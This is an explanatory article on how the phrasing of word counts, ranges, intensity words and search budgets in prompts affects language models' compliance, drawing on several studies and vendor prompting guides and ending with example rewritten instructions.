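The "avoid" form did worst, but only by 2.9 points, so the familiar advice to say what you want rather than what you don't want leaves much of the effect unexplained. Zhan and colleagues attribute the low score of "should be exactly N" to the number's late position. That explanation is doubtful, because N is the twelfth word in that sentence and the tenth in "consist of a total of exactly N words", which scored 11.5 points higher. The higher-scoring sentence also keeps "N words" together. The experiment can't separate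 these explanations, but keeping the number next to its unit takes no extra effort.

The averages also hide large differences between models, so the best phrasing for one model can be a poor choice for another. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 80.7% of the time with the plain form, 35.7% with the number at the end and 83.0% with "avoid". Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 49.3% with the plain form to 5.0% with "avoid". Putting the number at the end barely changed compliance for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

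Using "avoid" can also increase compliance. When the requirement was to reply only in JSON, compliance across six models was 20.6% with "avoid" and 13.1% with the plain form. Most of that gain came from GPT-4o mini, which went from 7.0% to 55.0%.

People had much less trouble with these wordings than models did, so an instruction can be clear to people and still work badly. Five annotators read six of the wordings, each with four different numbers, and judged whether the instruction required exactly N words. They agreed unanimously about "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet models complied with the second wording 12.2 points less often.

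### Asking for a range

Zhan and colleagues also asked six of the models for 8–12 words on the same tasks. With plain wording, 89.4% of answers were in the range. When the prompt asked for an exact count, the same six models gave the correct length about 47% of the time on average. Much of the difference arises simply because five lengths are acceptable instead of one.

Wording also mattered less for the range. Replacing the plain form with an "avoid" form lowered compliance by 8.8 points for the range, compared with about 25 points for exact counts. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance still fell from 73.7% to 49.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed above 98% with every wording.

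When these models missed the range under the plain wording, they apparently wrote more than 12 words about twice as often as they wrote fewer than 8. That fits models' tendency to settle in the upper part of a longer range.

### What "exactly" does to longer texts

Tests with answers of 5–12 words are a poor guide to how models handle a request for 500. *BELLMAN* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested longer answers while designing a system that shortens a model's answers when its servers are overloaded. The researchers asked models to summarise 100 research papers in 100 to 1,000 words. They compared three prompts on only one model, Gemma-3 27B, and "summarize in exactly N words" brought the lengths closest to the request. The paper shows the improvement on a chart but doesn't give a number, so its size is unknown.

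Reddy and colleagues also found that models followed limits in words significantly better than limits in tokens. Asking Gemma to be "concise" shortened its summaries, sometimes by a lot, but gave the researchers no way to request a slight cut. With numerical limits, they could request summaries 2% to 40% shorter than usual. A second model judged summaries cut by up to 20% to be about as similar in content to a typical summary as unrestricted summaries were to each other. So a limit that moderately shortens a summary may remove little of its content.

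"Exactly" is useful only when the user wants a specific length. If any answer under 500 words would do, asking for "exactly 500 words" may lead a model that would have written 350 words to add 150 more.

### Numbers that may change nothing

*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* contains a more doubtful warning that a word count close to the length OpenAI's o4-mini would have written anyway often fails to change its answer. Researchers at Google DeepMind had a program make small edits to 100 questions, mostly "how to" questions, and check whether the answer then fell below 50 words. A language model used the results to write lists of editing strategies that worked and that failed. The warning comes from the list for o4-mini.

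A model wrote this warning as a summary of many trials, and no measured effect supports it. The fixed 50-word test also distorts the lists, because an edit that asks for at least 200 words, or for 100–150, must fail the test even if the model follows it perfectly. This may be why the lists contradict each other. Those for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommend ranges, but according to the one for GPT-5-mini, that model tends not to follow them.

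The lists did help with their intended task, as edits guided by a list got GPT-5 below 50 words 86% of the time, compared with 33% for unguided edits. But a numerical limit can do harm even when answers already meet it. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's generous 1,000-word limit lengthened every model's answers. If a prompt will be reused often, it helps to run it a few times without a number before deciding whether to add one.

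### Words instead of numbers

A user might try to avoid thresholds by asking for something "slightly longer" or "much more thorough". *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested how ten such words affect a number that a model has to choose. Claude Haiku 4.5 controlled how a team of architects divided its time, and the prompt asked for more innovation, with wording that ranged from "slightly" to "drastically". Each word had 30 runs.

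When the prompt gave no starting point and the randomness setting was zero, the ten intensity words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50% of the team's time in every run. "Moderately" gave less, 45%, and the two strongest words gave 70%. So answers can bunch at a round number that isn't in the prompt. Tabach did not test a prompt without an intensity word, so 50% may be this model's default answer to any request for an increase.

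When the prompt stated the current share, that number usually affected the result more than the word describing the size of the change. At a starting share of 75%, all ten words gave a median of 80%. At 89%, the model made no change in any of the 30 runs with "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", but with "drastically" it usually raised the share slightly. When the prompt asked for an exact percentage, the model produced exactly that percentage.

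Tabach tested one small model on one invented task and didn't compare it with people, who may also disagree about whether "slightly" is less than "somewhat". Choosing a percentage is much easier than writing to a length. Still, someone who cares about the difference between 10% and 20% should state the figure.

### What developers recommend

Advice from the companies that make the models has moved away from detailed numerical control but still includes some numbers. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.1 says the model "adheres well to concrete length guidance" and gives the sample instruction "at most 2 concise sentences". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* still mentions retrieval budgets, but recommends describing the outcome and letting the model find an efficient way to reach it.

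OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends controlling the level of detail with a setting (low, medium or high) and suggests checking whether old instructions to "be concise" are still useful, since they can make answers too brief. For short answers, it advises stating what the model should cut first and what it must keep, such as the conclusion, the evidence and any important caveat. It reserves numerical limits for tool use, where a sample instruction tells the model to stop once a condition is met and sets a maximum number of retries after a failure.

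The sample prompts in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* contain no word counts or tool-call budgets. For instance, the instruction for preventing excessive testing is to run tests appropriate to the change, and to repeat or broaden them only if new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify it.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends explaining why an instruction matters. Its example replaces a bare ban on ellipses with an explanation that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. According to the guide, older Claude models accept a token budget for reasoning, but models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject requests that contain one and use named effort levels instead. Because an effort level doesn't guarantee a particular token count, the guide tells developers who need a firm limit to set one in software.

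Anthropic also advises showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, on the grounds that whatever confuses them will confuse Claude. That should catch ambiguous instructions, such as "at least 2–4 rounds" of searching, but it wouldn't catch "no length other than N words", which all five of Zhan and colleagues' annotators understood.

Most of this guidance comes without measurements, and the exceptions tested changes to whole prompts, so they don't show what removing a single number would do. OpenAI reports that leaner instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests and cut token use by 41–66%. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes removing over 80% of the standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, with no measurable loss on the company's coding tests.

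### Reading for what people want

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI writes that models should "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the document explains how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what someone wants.

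A model that reads instructions for intent could be drawn more strongly to a limit looser than the task needs, even though it might be expected to ignore the accidental features of a number. Unless the prompt explains where the number came from, the model may infer that someone who allows 1,000 words wants a long answer.

The Spec describes OpenAI's aims and doesn't measure its models' behavior. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice, so the update alone is little reason to expect models to treat numbers differently.

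### Matching the phrasing to the purpose

The right phrasing depends on why the number is there.

| Purpose | Phrasing to try first | Basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting a real cut-off, such as a form that rejects longer text | a limit or a minimum, but not both | tests of compliance |
| Keeping the length within loose bounds | a range | tests of compliance |
| Filling a particular space | a target with a tolerance | mostly reasoning |
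| Suiting the length to a reader or an occasion | the reason for the number | mostly reasoning |
| Getting thorough work | a test of quality | mostly reasoning |
| Controlling cost | a limit enforced by software | tests with agents |

When only one side matters, a maximum or a minimum is the natural choice. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's averages and the results for minimums in *LIFEBENCH* suggest that models comply fairly well with both at ordinary lengths. Even when models comply, a generous maximum can lengthen an essay, and a minimum can lead them to pad a list. Permission to return fewer items removed the padding on average in Barali and Paudel's lists, but nobody seems to have tested an equivalent for essays, such as "a shorter answer is fine if it covers everything".

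A range suits a user who has no preference between its ends. There is reasonably good evidence that models stay within ranges, but they may not use the whole interval. Many models write towards the top, so the upper number should be a length the user would be happy to get. A user who asks for "50–150 words" but wants 70 will likely get more.

A target with a tolerance, such as "about 600 words, give or take 100", permits the same lengths as "500–700 words" but also specifies which length is best. The experiments with "exactly" show that models can aim at a number, but they don't test whether stating a tolerance changes how models aim. The model might treat 600 as an exact requirement and pad or trim to reach it, which does little harm if the user has a 600-word space to fill.

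If the space has a firm edge, the target should be somewhat lower. Suppose a model's answers average the length it was asked for, with a standard deviation of 20 words, and 95% of them must fit into 200 words. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the user should ask for

$$200 - 1.645 \times 20 \approx 167 \text{ words}.$$

The calculation is simple, but estimating the 20 takes a few trial runs. A user who instead asks for "at most 167 words" may get something much shorter, because models often leave their own margin below a tight limit.

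Giving the reason for a number should help a model handle conflicts between the number and the task. For example, a model told that an audience has two minutes to listen can judge whether an extra sentence is worth including. But the model can also use the reason to override the number, so if the number is firm, the prompt should state that.

The case for giving the reason behind a requirement is based on Anthropic's advice and on the conversational account of why generous limits lengthen answers. Any test of whether reasons help would need a control, such as the unrelated sentence Nabi and colleagues used. Longer instructions can lower compliance, as they did for most of Zhan and colleagues' models, so it makes sense to put the requirement in a short sentence of its own and the reason in the next one.

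When a number stands in for thoroughness, a test of quality describes the goal more directly. A model can't satisfy "Check every claim against the original document" by adding an unnecessary fifth source. The model must also be able to check whether it has met the test, since "research this thoroughly" is as vague as "considerably".

An agent may not follow even a clear stopping test. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, small models recognised useless results but kept searching. Claude Sonnet 5 did better, so stopping tests may suit stronger models. But the experiment didn't give the agents an explicit stopping test, so a user who relies on one should check how the agent behaves when the test can't be met.

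Software is the only one of these options that can guarantee a limit. It can also apply rules based on more than a count. For example, Zhang and colleagues' program made agents answer after five useless results in a row. For text, a hard token limit is best used as a safeguard set far above the expected length, because it can cut an answer off mid-sentence. The limit Anthropic recommends covers the model's thinking as well as its answer, so thinking about a difficult question could use up the allowance before the answer is finished.

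Agents should usually be able to see a limit that could end their work, as Liu and colleagues' software repair test suggests. Software can't enforce a minimum by stopping the agent. It can return a short draft and ask for more, but this encourages padding unless the request specifies what is missing.

### Two instructions rewritten

Take the instruction "Write at least 500 words explaining how a heat pump works". If the writer chose 500 because short answers tend to be superficial, a better version might be:

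> Explain how a heat pump works to someone deciding whether to replace a gas boiler. Cover how it moves heat, how well it works in very cold weather, and what determines the running costs. Aim for about 500 words. Anything from 400 to 700 is fine.

The list of topics now serves the purpose of the minimum, and the tolerance allows a complete answer of 430 words. The topics may also lengthen the answer, as a list of aspects did in Ghiasvand and colleagues' photo critiques, so the writer should list only topics they want to read about.

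If 500 words is a real minimum because a course rejects anything shorter, the original sentence should stay almost as it is. The writer could add the reason and have a program count the words in the finished draft.

Now take "Use no more than eight searches to find out whether our supplier has raised its prices". The number is there to control cost, but it gives the agent no idea when it has done enough. A fuller version might be:

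> Find out whether our supplier has raised its prices this year. Stop as soon as the supplier's own price list settles the question or two independent reports agree. If you can't settle it, tell me what you found and what is still missing. You can make at most eight searches, but you don't need to use them all.

The software should then block a ninth search while still letting the agent write its answer. This avoids the penalty that Zhang and colleagues' agents faced if they spent every action on searching. If the model is small or the source often fails, the software could also end the search after several useless results in a row, since an instruction in the prompt may not be enough.

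Each part of these rewrites has some support, but nobody has tested the rewrites as a whole. The supplier instruction adds a stopping test, a way to report failure and a reassurance about unused searches, so if it works better than the original on a sample of real questions, the comparison won't show which addition helped. For prompts in general, OpenAI recommends starting from a version that works, removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests. Someone who uses the supplier instruction every day could do the same, counting searches as well as correct answers.
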